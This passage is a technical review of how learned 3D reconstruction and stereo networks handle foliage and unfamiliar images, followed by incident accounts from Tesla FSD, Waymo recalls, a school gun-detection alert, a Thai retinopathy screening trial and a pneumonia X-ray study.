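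Bratulić and colleagues trained a small extra network to estimate F from the internal values at each layer. In VGGT and Depth Anything 3, the estimates suddenly became good around the middle layers, while in DUSt3R they were already good in the early layers of the decoder. Just before the estimates became good, some of the reconstruction networks' attention heads, which determine how much each image patch draws on every other patch, began to link patches showing the same spot on the object.

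To test whether these links mattered, the researchers switched off the heads that matched best. In VGGT, disabling four heads in one layer caused large errors in the estimated cameras, while disabling heads in randomly chosen early or late layers had little effect. The networks therefore depend on matching. The experiment used simple rendered objects in pairs of images, and the heads may also have other functions.

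Bratulić and colleagues also showed that VGGT fills in missing information, which they call hallucination. They covered parts of one image with white patches, leaving nothing there to match. About half of the attention heads that had matched a patch before it was covered still linked it to the right place, and the camera estimates hardly got worse.

It was harmless here because the rest of the image was enough to locate the camera, and the cameras were only 10° to 25° apart. But the covered part of a hedge might contain a gap. The surrounding leaves are enough to locate the covered part in the image, but not to determine whether it has a gap. If a network continues the hedge across the gap, it returns a complete surface with a mistake in it, while a classical program would probably leave a hole.

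VGGT can use clues that classical matching misses. In scenes with several identical objects arranged in a circle, it could tell the objects apart by their shadows, while the classical methods failed. Without the shadows, every method failed. VGGT's early layers tend to link parts that look alike, such as chair legs, even when they are different legs. If later layers do not correct these links, VGGT could estimate the camera incorrectly, which is a particular concern with foliage.

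*Emergent Extreme-View Geometry in 3D Foundation Models* (Zhang, Tung and colleagues, 2025) tests VGGT on pairs of photographs that share no part of the scene, so there is nothing to match between them. The supplement also gives the errors for overlapping pairs. The table shows the median error in the estimated rotation between the two cameras.

| Overlap | Street scenes in Cambridge | Landmarks, camera turned in place | Landmarks, camera also moved |
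|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.8° | 1.0° | 1.1° |
| Small | 1.9° | 1.9° | 2.0° |
| None | 92.9° | 31.6° | 46.7° |

VGGT needed very little overlap to be accurate. With no overlap, its estimate was still within 30° of the correct answer for 49% of the landmark pairs in the middle column and 29% of the street pairs. If both cameras were level, a random compass direction would be that close only a sixth of the time. VGGT had learned something about how places are usually laid out, such as how the two halves of a symmetrical gate relate, and this helped more with landmarks than with streets. Zhang and colleagues think this is because the networks' training data included many photographs of landmarks but little that resembled the street scenes, where the photographer was walking forward.

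Low overlap between photographs is one condition in which models rely on learned expectations instead of evidence. *GeoCond* (2026) lists low overlap, extreme rotation and low parallax (points hardly shift between photographs) as conditions in which models such as VGGT can fail silently. VGGT also failed on the industrial parts, where overlap was high because every photograph showed the same small object from above.

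Turning every photograph upside down does not make the geometry harder, because the same points still match and each camera has only rolled by 180°. According to Bratulić and colleagues, a network that had learned a geometric mechanism would be about as robust to unfamiliar scenes as the classical methods. The results on industrial parts are evidence against this. VGGT has such a mechanism, but it learned from photographs which patches to match, and this matching can fail on unfamiliar images.

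## Measurements on foliage

Trees and hedges are common in photographs, unlike the kind of industrial parts on which VGGT failed, but both classical and learned methods still often reconstruct foliage badly. Some of the causes lie in the geometry of leaves and branches, which affects any method that works from photographs, and others lie in the data used to train learned methods.

### Why leaves and branches are hard

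For a stereo camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a baseline of 0.12 m, a disparity of d pixels corresponds to a depth of 120/d metres. A leaf 5 cm wide at a distance of 4 m has a disparity of 30 pixels and is 12.5 pixels wide in the image. To cover depths from 2 m to 14 m, software has to search disparities from 60 down to 8.6 pixels, a range of about four leaf widths. In a dense hedge, several similar leaves can lie within that range. Wrongly matching the leaf to its neighbour changes the disparity by roughly one leaf width, which puts the leaf at 2.8 m or 6.9 m instead of 4 m.

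A branch 3 cm thick at the same distance is 7.5 pixels wide. Classical stereo methods compare small windows of pixels, and a window wider than the branch is largely background. Feed-forward models lose more detail because they shrink the photograph first. VGGT shrinks an image from 1,920 pixels wide to 518, which leaves the branch 2 pixels wide, and then processes the image in patches of 14 × 14 pixels.

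If half of such a window or patch shows a branch at 4 m and the other half shows background at 14 m, the disparities are 30 and 8.6 pixels. A method that averages them gets 19.3 pixels, which puts a surface at 6.2 m, in empty air.

Endpoint error can hide this mistake. The averaged answer is wrong by 10.7 pixels everywhere. A method that assigns the whole patch to the branch is right for half of the pixels and wrong by 21.4 pixels for the rest, so its mean endpoint error is also 10.7 pixels. However, the D1 error, the share of pixels off by more than 3 pixels, is 100% for the averaged surface and 50% for the other method.

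Each camera also sees the background through different gaps. If leaves cover half of each image in an irregular pattern, roughly half of the background that one camera sees is hidden from the other. About a quarter of all pixels then have no correct match.

Wind adds an error whenever a single camera takes the photographs one after another. If the branch moves 1 cm sideways between two photographs, it shifts by 2.5 pixels in the image, and its computed distance changes from 4 m to 3.7 m or 4.4 m, depending on the direction. A stereo camera avoids this error by taking both images at once. In MIT's *Advancing Urban Tree Monitoring with AI-Powered Digital Twins*, Sara Beery, who also led the camera-trap study, says that photogrammetry works very well on static objects, but that even a gentle breeze can greatly change a tree's structure from one moment to the next.

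A survey of a chapel in the Austrian Alps gives some idea of how much these difficulties matter when no training distribution is involved. For *Using NeRFs for UAV-based 3D reconstruction of complex scenes*, Schulte, Akwensi and Winiwarter took 105 drone photographs of the chapel and the surrounding trees, and scanned the site with a laser from 16 positions. They compared classical multi-view stereo (MVS) with a neural radiance field (NeRF), a network they trained from scratch to reproduce these photographs. Neither method had learned from other scenes.

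The NeRF covered 86.7% of the scene to within 30 cm, compared with 66.6% for MVS, but its points were less precise, with a standard deviation from the reference of 15 cm compared with 11 cm. The NeRF recovered much more of the lower layers of the trees, but its grass was noisy. MVS also left gaps on the chapel, where it covered 68.2% at a stricter tolerance of 10 cm, so leaves are not the only reason for its gaps, although dense vegetation does hide one side of the building.

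### How training sets lose their trees

A network could learn to handle some of these difficulties from examples, but it would need correct depths for many leaves. Developers get depths from laser scanners and other sensors, from SfM, or from computer-rendered scenes. Depths from sensors and SfM tend to leave foliage out.

The laser case is clearest in *An evaluation of Deep Learning based stereo dense matching dataset shift*, a study of aerial stereo photographs by Wu, Vallet and colleagues (2024). They built six datasets from four areas in Germany, France, the Netherlands and Ireland, with laser scans as ground truth. In two of the datasets, the photographs were about a year older than the scans, so buildings or plants could have changed in between.

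To remove pairs with such changes, they ran semi-global matching (SGM), a classical stereo method, and set aside every pair in which more than 60% of the pixels were off by more than one pixel. They trained a stereo network, PSMNet, on the remaining pairs, then ran it on all the pairs and discarded those in which more than 40% of the pixels were off by more than one pixel.

The second step was meant to recover pairs that were hard to match but had not changed. However, PSMNet was trained only on pairs that SGM matched well, so it probably did badly on trees too. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the filter removed vegetation, and that they could not tell whether the plants had changed or were just hard to match. They filtered the test pairs the same way, so test scores on these two datasets are also a poor guide to performance on trees.

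The study does show how much the training images matter for aerial photographs in general. Its measure is the relative gain over SGM,

gain = (p / p_SGM − 1) × 100%

where p is the share of pixels within 3 pixels of the true disparity. The table gives PSMNet's lowest and highest gains over seven test sets (one of the six datasets appears in two versions).

| PSMNet's final training images | Lowest gain | Highest gain |
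|---|---|---|
| Street scenes from a car (the KITTI dataset) | −24.0% | −15.7% |
| Aerial photographs of other areas | +3.3% | +9.6% |
| Aerial photographs from the same dataset | +5.2% | +16.6% |

The network's design and the test photographs stayed the same, so the training images caused the difference. MC-CNN, which uses a network only to compare small image windows and classical optimisation for the rest, was much less sensitive to the choice of training images. After training on street scenes, its gains ranged from −2.4% to +5.6%.

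These percentages cover trees, roofs and roads together. Wu and colleagues compared trees and buildings only by eye, and judged that the street-trained networks worked better on buildings. A classical method that assumes locally flat surfaces also did badly at the edges of vegetation, so hand-written assumptions can suit foliage as poorly as those a network learns from street scenes.

SfM labels probably have a similar bias. For VGGT-Ω, Wang and colleagues collected about 40 million internet-style videos and used a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images, to predict which ones SfM could reconstruct. The model rejected half as too difficult. They also left unlabelled another 40% that it classed as likely to give inaccurate results, for reasons including a lack of non-repeating texture. They kept each remaining video only if COLMAP could place at least 99.5% of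 its frames, and further checks removed inconsistent depths. About 800,000 sequences remained. This procedure favours scenes that classical matching handles well, so it probably rejects foliage more often than buildings.

Some developers prefer rendered scenes because these have an exact depth for every leaf. *Depth Anything 3* (2025) describes real depth labels as poor and uses only rendered data to train a teacher network, which then labels the real images. *Depth Anything V2* (2024) takes a similar approach. The table summarises the training data of the main models in this section.

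| Model | Training images | Source of the depth labels |
|---|---|---|
| VGGT | 17 datasets, mostly of objects, rooms, streets and landmarks | Sensors, SfM and rendering |
| VGGT-Ω | About 4 million labelled sequences, plus 18 million unlabelled videos | Sensors, SfM and rendering |
| Depth Anything 3 | Rendered objects and scenes, plus real images | Rendering, and a teacher trained only on rendered images |
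| Depth Anything V2 | 62 million real images | A teacher trained on five rendered datasets |
| RAFT-Stereo, IGEV++ and similar stereo networks | Scene Flow, a set of over 39,000 rendered stereo pairs | Rendering |
| DEFOM, a stereo network | Scene Flow, plus everything behind Depth Anything V2, which it contains | Rendering and the Depth Anything V2 teacher |

None of the datasets that Wang and colleagues name for VGGT specialises in vegetation, though leaves must appear in many of the outdoor images. *OmniVGGT* (2025) labels seven of them by scene type: two indoor, two outdoor, two mixed and one of single objects. An outdoor scene can be a street or a forest, so these labels do not show how much foliage VGGT was trained on. VGGT-Ω's list does include EDEN, a dataset of rendered gardens, and other datasets with forests and open landscapes.

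### The BotanicGarden benchmark

The benchmark by Zhong and colleagues is the most direct comparison of learned and classical methods on foliage. It uses the BotanicGarden dataset, which a robot recorded with cameras and a laser scanner (LiDAR) as it travelled through a botanical garden. The dataset was built to test navigation, so it did not include depth for each photograph.

Zhong and colleagues construct that depth from the laser scans. The robot's movement distorts each scan, so they use its known path to correct for this and to work out where the camera was for each photograph. They then combine 21 neighbouring scans, project the points into the photograph and keep the nearest point in each pixel.

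Many of the remaining points are invisible to the camera. The scans come from slightly different positions, so the laser can hit a bush that a trunk hides from the camera. If no laser point on the trunk falls in the same pixel, the trunk gets the bush's depth there. To find such errors, the researchers sort each point's neighbours in the image by depth and split them into layers wherever there is a large gap. The point's visibility score is

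σ = 1 − (share of neighbours in nearer layers)

Suppose a point on a bush at 14 m has 75 neighbours, and 45 of them lie on a trunk at 4 m. Its score is 1 − 45/75 = 0.4, which is below the threshold of 0.7, so the filter removes it. The filter also removes background points that the camera can see between leaves if the leaves account for more than 30% of the neighbours. The reference is therefore probably sparse where the camera looks through foliage, which is also where matching is hardest.

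A second filter tests visibility from the 3D arrangement of the points. Finally, the researchers restore points whose depth is within 3 cm of a learned depth model's estimate. One of the models used for this, Depth Anything 3, is also evaluated in the benchmark. This overlap probably has little effect, because the step added only about 2.5% more points in simulated scenes, and every point's position still comes from the laser.

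In the simulated scenes, where the true depth is known, only 36% of the reference depths were within 3 cm of the truth. The benchmark uses the same 3 cm as its threshold for a correct point, so its percentages are better for comparing methods than as absolute error rates.

The benchmark has ten sequences of 200 stereo frames. The SfM programs received the camera's calibration, and each ran both with one camera and with the stereo pair. The table shows the more accurate version for each matcher, after alignment with the reference. SIFT is a hand-designed feature, while LoFTR and RoMa v2 are learned matchers used in otherwise classical SfM. MASt3R-SfM combines SfM with the learned point maps of MASt3R, and MapAnything is another feed-forward model. Accuracy and completeness are average distances, so smaller is better.

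| Method | Sequences finished | Accuracy | Completeness | Surface covered to within 3 cm | Pixels with a depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGT | 10 | 0.31 m | 0.68 m | 41% | 100% |
| VGGT-Ω | 10 | 0.28 m | 0.22 m | 48% | 100% |
| Depth Anything 3 | 10 | 0.33 m | 0.40 m | 40% | 100% |
| MapAnything | 10 | 0.34 m | 0.40 m | 32% | 69% |
| MASt3R-SfM | 10 | 0.33 m | 0.32 m | 18% | 22% |
| SfM with SIFT | 10 | 0.19 m | 0.36 m | 4% | 0.2% |
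| SfM with LoFTR | 10 | 0.19 m | 0.20 m | 13% | 0.9% |
| SfM with RoMa v2 | 7 | 0.09 m | 0.15 m | 19% | 0.9% |

SfM with RoMa v2 was about three times as accurate as the best feed-forward model, but it estimated depth for fewer than 1% of pixels and failed on three sequences, which its averages exclude. If those sequences were the hardest, as seems likely, its real advantage is smaller than the one in the table. It also took about 17 seconds per image, compared with 0.03 seconds for VGGT-Ω.

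The two completeness columns rank the methods differently. RoMa v2 has the best average distance because its few points are spread over the whole garden, so most of the true surface has a point within a few tens of centimetres. But only 19% of the surface has a point within 3 cm, compared with 48% for VGGT-Ω. A robot could use either result to find roughly where the hedges are, but the SfM model is missing most of the surface someone would need to measure a hedge's shape.

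Only the accuracy score penalises the repeated trunks, crowns and hedges in the feed-forward models' output, and it does not distinguish them from ordinary noise. Discarding the half of the points with the lowest confidence scores made the models' reconstructions more accurate but less complete.

Part of the repetition could come from how the benchmark ran the networks. To save memory, Zhong and colleagues processed the frames in groups of 16, with 8 frames shared between neighbouring groups, and joined the results. Each 200-frame sequence therefore has 24 groups and 23 joins, and a poor join can shift everything after it. Wang and colleagues report that VGGT-Ω can process more than 1,000 frames at once on a GPU with 80 GB of memory, so all 200 frames could be run together to find out how many of the extra trunks come from the joins.

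Joins cannot explain all of the duplicate trunks. The benchmark also includes networks that estimate depth from one photograph and do not estimate camera positions. When the researchers placed these depth maps in the scene using the reference cameras, trunks still appeared more than once, because the estimated depth of the same trunk changed from frame to frame. If one frame places a trunk at its correct distance of 5 m and another places it 10% too far away, the model contains two trunks half a metre apart. Before any filtering, VGGT's average depth error in the garden was 17%, even after the researchers had corrected the scale and offset of every frame.

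### A forest without ground truth

In Canterbury, New Zealand, researchers want drones to prune radiata pines, which requires depth estimates accurate to the centimetre level at 1 to 2 m. *Generalization Evaluation of Deep Stereo Matching Methods for UAV-Based Forestry Applications* (Lin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduced a dataset for this purpose, with 5,313 stereo pairs selected from several hundred thousand. The pairs show branches 3 to 8 cm thick, repetitive foliage, and depth jumps of more than 10 m. The dataset has no laser measurements, so nobody can calculate an error on these images.

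The forest images have no ground truth, so the researchers ran stereo networks on four benchmarks that do, mostly of indoor and street scenes. DEFOM had the best average rank. They then compared DEFOM with IGEV++ by eye on the forest images, presenting three scenes, and chose DEFOM's output as the "gold-standard" reference for future tests.

They preferred DEFOM partly because its depth maps were smoother and had cleaner skies, while IGEV++ kept finer detail in the branches but was noisier. A follow-up, *Towards Gold-Standard Depth Estimation for Tree Branches in UAV Forestry* (Lin, Xue and colleagues, 2026), also counts DEFOM's smooth transitions at branch edges in its favour. Smoothness is a doubtful criterion here because the true depth at an edge jumps from the branch to whatever is behind it. A smooth transition from 4 m to 14 m includes depths such as 6.2 m, where there is no surface.

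The first paper also reported what it called a catastrophic failure of RAFT-Stereo on ETH3D, one of the four benchmarks. The model had an endpoint error of 26.23 pixels, and its error exceeded 3 pixels at 98% of image locations. It performed normally on street scenes. Lin and colleagues noticed that its disparities on ETH3D were negative, which is impossible for a point in front of a stereo pair, and suspected a fault in the implementation.

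RAFT-Stereo's original result appears to come from a reversed sign. Its average prediction was −13.09 pixels, while the average true disparity was about 13. Flipping the sign of correct disparities would give an error of about 26 pixels. In the 2026 follow-up, RAFT-Stereo's error on ETH3D is 0.27 pixels, and only 0.88% of its pixels are off by more than 3. The original result is therefore not evidence of out-of-distribution failure, although the first paper used it to argue that one benchmark can hide a method's weaknesses.

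Two other figures changed between the papers. IGEV's endpoint error on Middlebury, a benchmark of indoor scenes, fell from 21.91 to 4.99 pixels. The camera's baseline changed from 12 cm to 6.3 cm, which affects every distance calculated from a disparity. For example, at a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a disparity of 30 pixels corresponds to a distance of 4 m with the first baseline and 2.1 m with the second.

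The follow-up still gives DEFOM an average rank of 1.75, but its corrected results put DEFOM fourth on ETH3D, second on one street benchmark and first on the other two, which averages to 2. That is the best average of the eight networks. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the networks' designs. Both papers describe all the networks as trained on Scene Flow, but DEFOM contains Depth Anything V2, whose 62 million real training images may well include trees.

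### Scoring one model against another

Lin and colleagues plan to publish DEFOM's depth maps with the dataset so that other researchers can score networks against them. The maps would be a pseudo-reference, a model's output used in place of measured ground truth. A network would therefore score well for agreeing with DEFOM, even where DEFOM is wrong.

DEFOM might blend a branch with its background and give a disparity of 19.3 pixels where the true value is 30. Measured against DEFOM's output, a network that gives the correct 30 pixels would have an error of 10.7 pixels, while one that blends them in the same way would have an error of zero.

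More generally, let a network's disparity errors have a root-mean-square size of s, and the reference's errors a size of r, with a correlation of ρ between the two. The measured error m then follows from

m² = s² + r² − 2ρsr

If the reference error is r = 3 pixels, a perfect network (s = 0) has a measured error of 3 pixels. A network with the same error as the reference (s = 3) has a measured error of 1.3 pixels if the correlation between their errors is ρ = 0.9. Any network with 0 < s < 2ρr ranks above the perfect one. With these values, that means any network with an error below 5.4 pixels, almost twice the reference error.

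Nobody knows ρ for the Canterbury images. It is probably high for other networks that contain Depth Anything V2, and for any network trained on DEFOM's output. Two networks with different designs can also share errors if both were trained on Scene Flow. The ranking would then favour networks that share DEFOM's errors, and a new method that recovered thin branches better than DEFOM could look worse.

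Pseudo-references can still reveal errors much larger than their own. VGGT-Ω's reconstructions from 70 images were good enough to show that other networks had reconstructed one building as several. Differences of a pixel or two around branches don't reliably indicate an error in the tested network, since the reference may well be wrong by that much. Lin and colleagues leave a comparison with laser measurements to future work. Laser scans of even a few trees would give an estimate of r, and of ρ for each network tested.

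The same problem exists in training. The final Depth Anything V2 models learned only from real images labelled by a teacher model, which had learned only from rendered images. If the teacher fills the gaps between leaves, the final models learn to do the same, and their training data has no measured depth to correct the error.

### Missing examples or hard scenes

The existing measurements support both explanations for the failures on foliage. PSMNet trained on street scenes did far worse than SGM on aerial photographs, but it did better than SGM after training on aerial photographs of other places, so missing training examples can cause large errors. However, aerial photographs differ from street scenes in camera position and range of disparities as well as in the objects they show, and there are no separate scores for trees.

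VGGT-Ω's training set was more than 15 times as large as VGGT's and included gardens and forests. In the botanical garden, VGGT-Ω's average completeness distance was about a third of VGGT's, though its accuracy was only slightly better. The researchers had also changed the architecture, so the added vegetation may account for only part of the improvement.

SfM with SIFT has no training distribution, and it recovered a depth for only 0.2% of the garden's pixels. This is weak evidence that leaves are inherently difficult, because SfM is always sparse. SGM, which tries to match every pixel, gave a depth for 51% of them, but only 4% of those depths were within 3% of the reference. For FoundationStereo, a learned stereo network, only 3% of depths were that accurate. Correcting each frame's scale and offset raised FoundationStereo's share from 3% to 24% for depths of up to 10 m, so some of the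 error for both methods may come from the calibration of the stereo cameras rather than the inherent difficulty of foliage.

The two explanations are also connected. Wu's filter and the checks behind VGGT-Ω's labels remove scenes for being hard to match, so difficulty is one reason examples are missing.

Separating the two would take an experiment like the one in which Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed sketches and paintings from CLIP's training data. Researchers would train two copies of one network on equally many rendered scenes, leaving out all vegetation for one copy. They would then test both copies on rendered foliage, and the copy trained with foliage on buildings at the same distances too. If E is the test error, then

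missing examples = E(trained without foliage, tested on foliage) − E(trained with foliage, tested on foliage)

difficulty = E(trained with foliage, tested on foliage) − E(trained with foliage, tested on buildings)

If the errors were 12, 7 and 2 pixels, each cause would account for 5 pixels of the 10-pixel gap. Training on tree images can reduce only the first part. The second part is an upper limit on the inherent difficulty, because still more foliage in training or a better network might reduce it.

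Rendering would also let researchers change one cause of difficulty at a time, such as by giving every leaf its own pattern, thickening the branches, or stopping the wind. If individual leaf patterns removed most of the remaining error, repeated texture would be the main obstacle. If thicker branches did, higher image resolution would be the more promising remedy. Rendered leaves may be easier than real ones, so the last step would be to repeat the test on real trees on a still day, with synchronised cameras and a simultaneous laser scan.

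## Incidents and field trials of deployed systems

Accident investigators work from logs, whatever documents the manufacturer provides, and sometimes a video. They can usually establish what a system did, but not whether its training set contained images similar to the accident scene. Unlike researchers, they cannot retrain the network with and without certain images to test their effect.

### Glare, fog and dust on the road

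Tesla's Full Self-Driving steers and brakes using camera images alone, while the driver supervises. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it added a degradation detection system, which is meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration began investigating this system in October 2024 after four reported crashes. By March 2026, the agency had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal.

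According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla's FSD did not detect common conditions such as glare, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed additional crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla began developing an update to the warning system in June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine cases.

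Glare and fog may have been too rare in the training data, but they can also destroy information. If low sun saturates the pixels where a car should appear, the image contains no trace of the car, so no amount of training would let a network detect it from that image. The warning system has an easier task because it only needs to recognise the glare, which is visible.

In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla in July, NHTSA asks how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust are in the datasets behind two versions of the warning system. It also asks for their counts of misses and false alarms. Whether these conditions were absent from training is therefore an open question. NHTSA describes them as relatively common in driving, which makes complete absence unlikely, but they could still have been too rare in the data for the system to learn them well.

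The system may also detect a problem correctly but fail to alert the driver. In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla why it made these changes, how it reduced false detections and the unnecessary braking they caused, and whether that reduction led to more missed detections.

When NHTSA moved the investigation to its next stage in March, it widened the scope from about 2.4 million to 3.2 million vehicles and added six recent incidents for analysis. NHTSA extended Tesla's deadline to 23 September for all or part of its answers to eight of the 24 questions (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The extension did not cover the question about training data, so that answer was due on 12 August.

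### Barriers, floods and closed lanes

Waymo's robotaxis carry lidar and radar as well as cameras, and have no driver to warn. Waymo owns the cars, so it usually carries out a recall by updating their software. It must also file a *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* with NHTSA explaining the defect. Four of these reports cover situations that might seem unfamiliar: chains and gates (*25E-034*, 2025), school buses (*25E084*, 2025), a flooded road (*26E026*, 2026), and freeway construction zones (*26E035*, 2026).

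| Report filed | What the cars encountered | What they did | Waymo's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Chains, gates and similar barriers | Hit them in 16 known cases, without injuries | How the software detected the object or how it responded |
| December 2025 | School buses with flashing red lights | Stopped or slowed, then drove on too early | A change in how the software predicted other road users' behaviour |
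| May 2026 | A flooded road with a 40 mph limit | Slowed down and drove on | The car had detected the water but did not stop |
| July 2026 | Closed freeway ramps and lanes | Drove in, in 13 cases described | Avoiding other hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both |

In the flood, the car detected the danger and then made a bad decision. The car in the school bus case had also responded to the bus before it failed. Its software then classified the car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, so the car moved on to get out of the way. The flood recall was therefore not a failure on unfamiliar images, and the school bus recall probably wasn't either.

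Waymo's explanation for the school bus incidents may be incomplete. It finished installing the fix on 17 November 2025. According to *NHTSA opened a recall query*, an entry in the online registry The Machine Record, NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 because most of the reported incidents had happened after that date. The fix may still have helped, because the faulty version was in wide use for about two months, while almost a year passed between the fix and the inquiry. If there had been 20 incidents in the first period and 30 in the second, for example, the monthly rate would have fallen by about three quarters. But if Waymo had found the only cause, there should have been hardly any incidents after the fix.

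The chains and gates are a better candidate for out-of-distribution failure. A chain across a driveway is thin and leaves most of the background visible, much like the branches that stereo networks miss. But Waymo's wording doesn't make clear whether the software overlooked the chains or detected them and responded badly.

The freeway incidents give the clearest evidence of a recognition failure. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix "did not recognize and drove past ramp closure signs", according to the report. In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Cones and signs are familiar objects, so the unfamiliar part may have been their arrangement on a freeway, but the report does not describe the training data.

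The remedy made cars slow down when they detected a possible construction zone, which suggests that the earlier software did not respond cautiously enough in that situation. Waymo's safety committee reviewed the incidents. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a couple whose robotaxi sped through a construction zone in May with police in pursuit.

All the affected cars had the new software by 29 June. Wilkins reports that cars entered closed lanes at least eight more times between 1 October and 6 November, and three more times within days of another update. California then barred the cars from its freeways. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* gives the state's reasons, which include three cars that entered construction zones near Burlingame and one that tried to pass a police car holding back traffic.

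Waymo announced two more recalls days after California banned robotaxis from freeways (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). One concerns closed lanes, and the other concerns cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of vehicles at 4,488. When Waymo filed the recalls, it was still working on a remedy for the closed lanes and had reported no related collisions or injuries.

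### A gun alert at a school

The school system in Baltimore County, Maryland, uses Omnilert, software that searches security camera images for firearms. On 20 October 2025, after the software flagged a student as possibly armed, police officers pointed their guns at him outside Kenwood High School and handcuffed him. He told The Banner, a local news outlet, that they found only a crisp bag.

Omnilert's software sends its alerts to trained reviewers, who decide whether to call the police. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the times for one false alert. It came at 7:04 p.m., and the reviewers had caught the mistake and cancelled the alert by 7:06. At 7:17 the principal, who had not noticed the cancellation, reported the alert to a police officer assigned to the school. The officer called the local precinct, and the first patrol arrived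 at 7:23. State investigators found that zooming in on the image on a phone could make users overlook the cancellation.

Accounts differ on what caused the alert. The Banner reports that an Omnilert spokesperson attributed it to lighting on the bag and other problems with the image. Maryland's inspector general for education concluded that the position and angle of the student's hand triggered it, not the bag. The detector may need more training images of shiny packaging if the company is right, or of people holding harmless objects at hip level if the inspector general is. Neither explanation includes a comparison with the training set. The company could test both explanations by editing the bag out of the image and running the detector again, much as researchers change one factor at a time in rendered scenes.

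False alarms are also routine for this system. Staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. This can happen even if the detector is very accurate, because guns are rare in schools. Suppose it checks one image per second from each of 7,000 cameras for ten hours a day, or about 250 million images a day. If it wrongly flags one image in 100 million, it produces about 900 false alarms a year. A single false alarm is therefore weak evidence that the image was unlike the training data.

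The school system retrained its administrators and police partners in November 2025. Its contract with Omnilert runs until 2027.

### Refused photographs in Thai clinics

A system can also reject an image instead of classifying it. In 2020, Beede and colleagues described how nurses in 11 Thai clinics used a Google system that detects diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage, in photographs of the retina. In the first six months, it rejected 393 of 1,838 images (21%) because their quality was too low. Poor lighting was a common reason, since most of the clinics had no dedicated room they could darken.

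Everyone involved could see this failure. The nurses could take another photograph, but if the system rejected that too, the patient had to see a specialist, which could mean travelling to a hospital on another day. Some nurses were frustrated because they could read images that the system rejected.

Whether a refusal is worthwhile depends on the alternative. If p is the probability that the system would miss the disease in a given image, refusing makes sense when

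p × (cost of a missed case) > cost of a referral

If a missed case is as bad as 50 unnecessary hospital trips, the system should refuse an image when its chance of missing a case is above 2%. The number of refusals doesn't show whether Google chose a good threshold. To find out, specialists would have to grade the 393 rejected images and compare their grades with those the network would have given.

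The cause is clearer here than in the crashes because the researchers watched the nurses work and saw a quality check reject the dark, blurry photographs, as it was designed to do. But they did not test whether the training set lacked similar photographs. In a larger Thai trial, published by Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues in 2022, the system detected sight-threatening disease with 94.7% accuracy.

### X-rays from other hospitals

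Medical researchers can sometimes identify the cause of a failure because they control the training set. In 2018, Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia using chest X-rays from Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health. Its AUROC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two institutions, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University. Doctors were not using the network on patients, so this was not a field trial.

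About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the NIH. Recognising the hospital was therefore a useful shortcut, and a network trained to do so was right more than 99.9% of the time. The value of this shortcut is easy to calculate. If a is the share of pneumonia X-rays that come from Mount Sinai and b is the share of the other X-rays that do, ranking by hospital alone gives

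AUROC = ½ (1 + a − b)

With a at about 0.91 and b at about 0.20, the result is roughly 0.86, without any information about the patient's lungs. The shortcut would not have helped in Indiana, where every X-ray came from the same source.

Zech and colleagues then changed the pneumonia rates in the training data. When both institutions had the same rate, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its own test set. When one had ten times the rate of the other, the network scored higher on its own test set but not in Indiana. This is direct evidence that the difference in rates caused part of the gap.

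*What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, an August 2026 preprint, applies similar tests to newer models that learn from X-rays paired with written reports. According to the preprint, both the images and the text can contain signals specific to one dataset, such as the type of scanner or a hospital's reporting style. One test measures how well the source of an X-ray can be recovered from a model's internal features. If the source can be recovered, the model has the information it needs for a shortcut, but changing the training data, as Zech and colleagues did, is a better test of whether it uses that information.

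The labels can also distort such comparisons. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that the labels in the NIH's public X-ray collection come from radiology reports, not from a check of each image. A network can therefore lose points for a correct answer. To address this, the preprint repeats its main test on images in which a radiologist had outlined each pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. It finds that a good average can hide a severe drop in performance on a single diagnosis, which a hospital could miss if it checks only overall accuracy.

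### What incident records leave out

Nine crashes in poor visibility do not show how dangerous FSD is in glare. For that, NHTSA would need the relative risk:

relative risk = (crashes in glare / miles in glare) ÷ (other crashes / other miles)

Suppose 1% of all crashes happen in glare. The risk per mile in glare is then about twice as high as in other conditions if glare accounts for 0.5% of the miles, and about half as high if it accounts for 2%. In its letter, NHTSA requests monthly mileage for each driving mode, but not for each kind of weather or light.

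The crash count may also be too low. NHTSA believes that limitations in Tesla's data and labelling may have caused under-reporting. In a letter about Tesla's crash data, Senator Markey's office adds that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that would have reported it, so some of the worst cases may be missing. Public attention introduces a different bias. Newspapers covered the crisp bag alert because armed police responded to it, whereas reviewers cancelled thousands of other alerts.

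Even a complete list of incidents would rarely show what caused them. In all four Waymo reports in the table, Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect blank or marked it "not reported", although it gave partial explanations elsewhere. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, describes five crashes in which cars using openpilot, another driver-assistance system, hit stopped vehicles. Stopped vehicles are common, so unfamiliarity is only one of several possible explanations.

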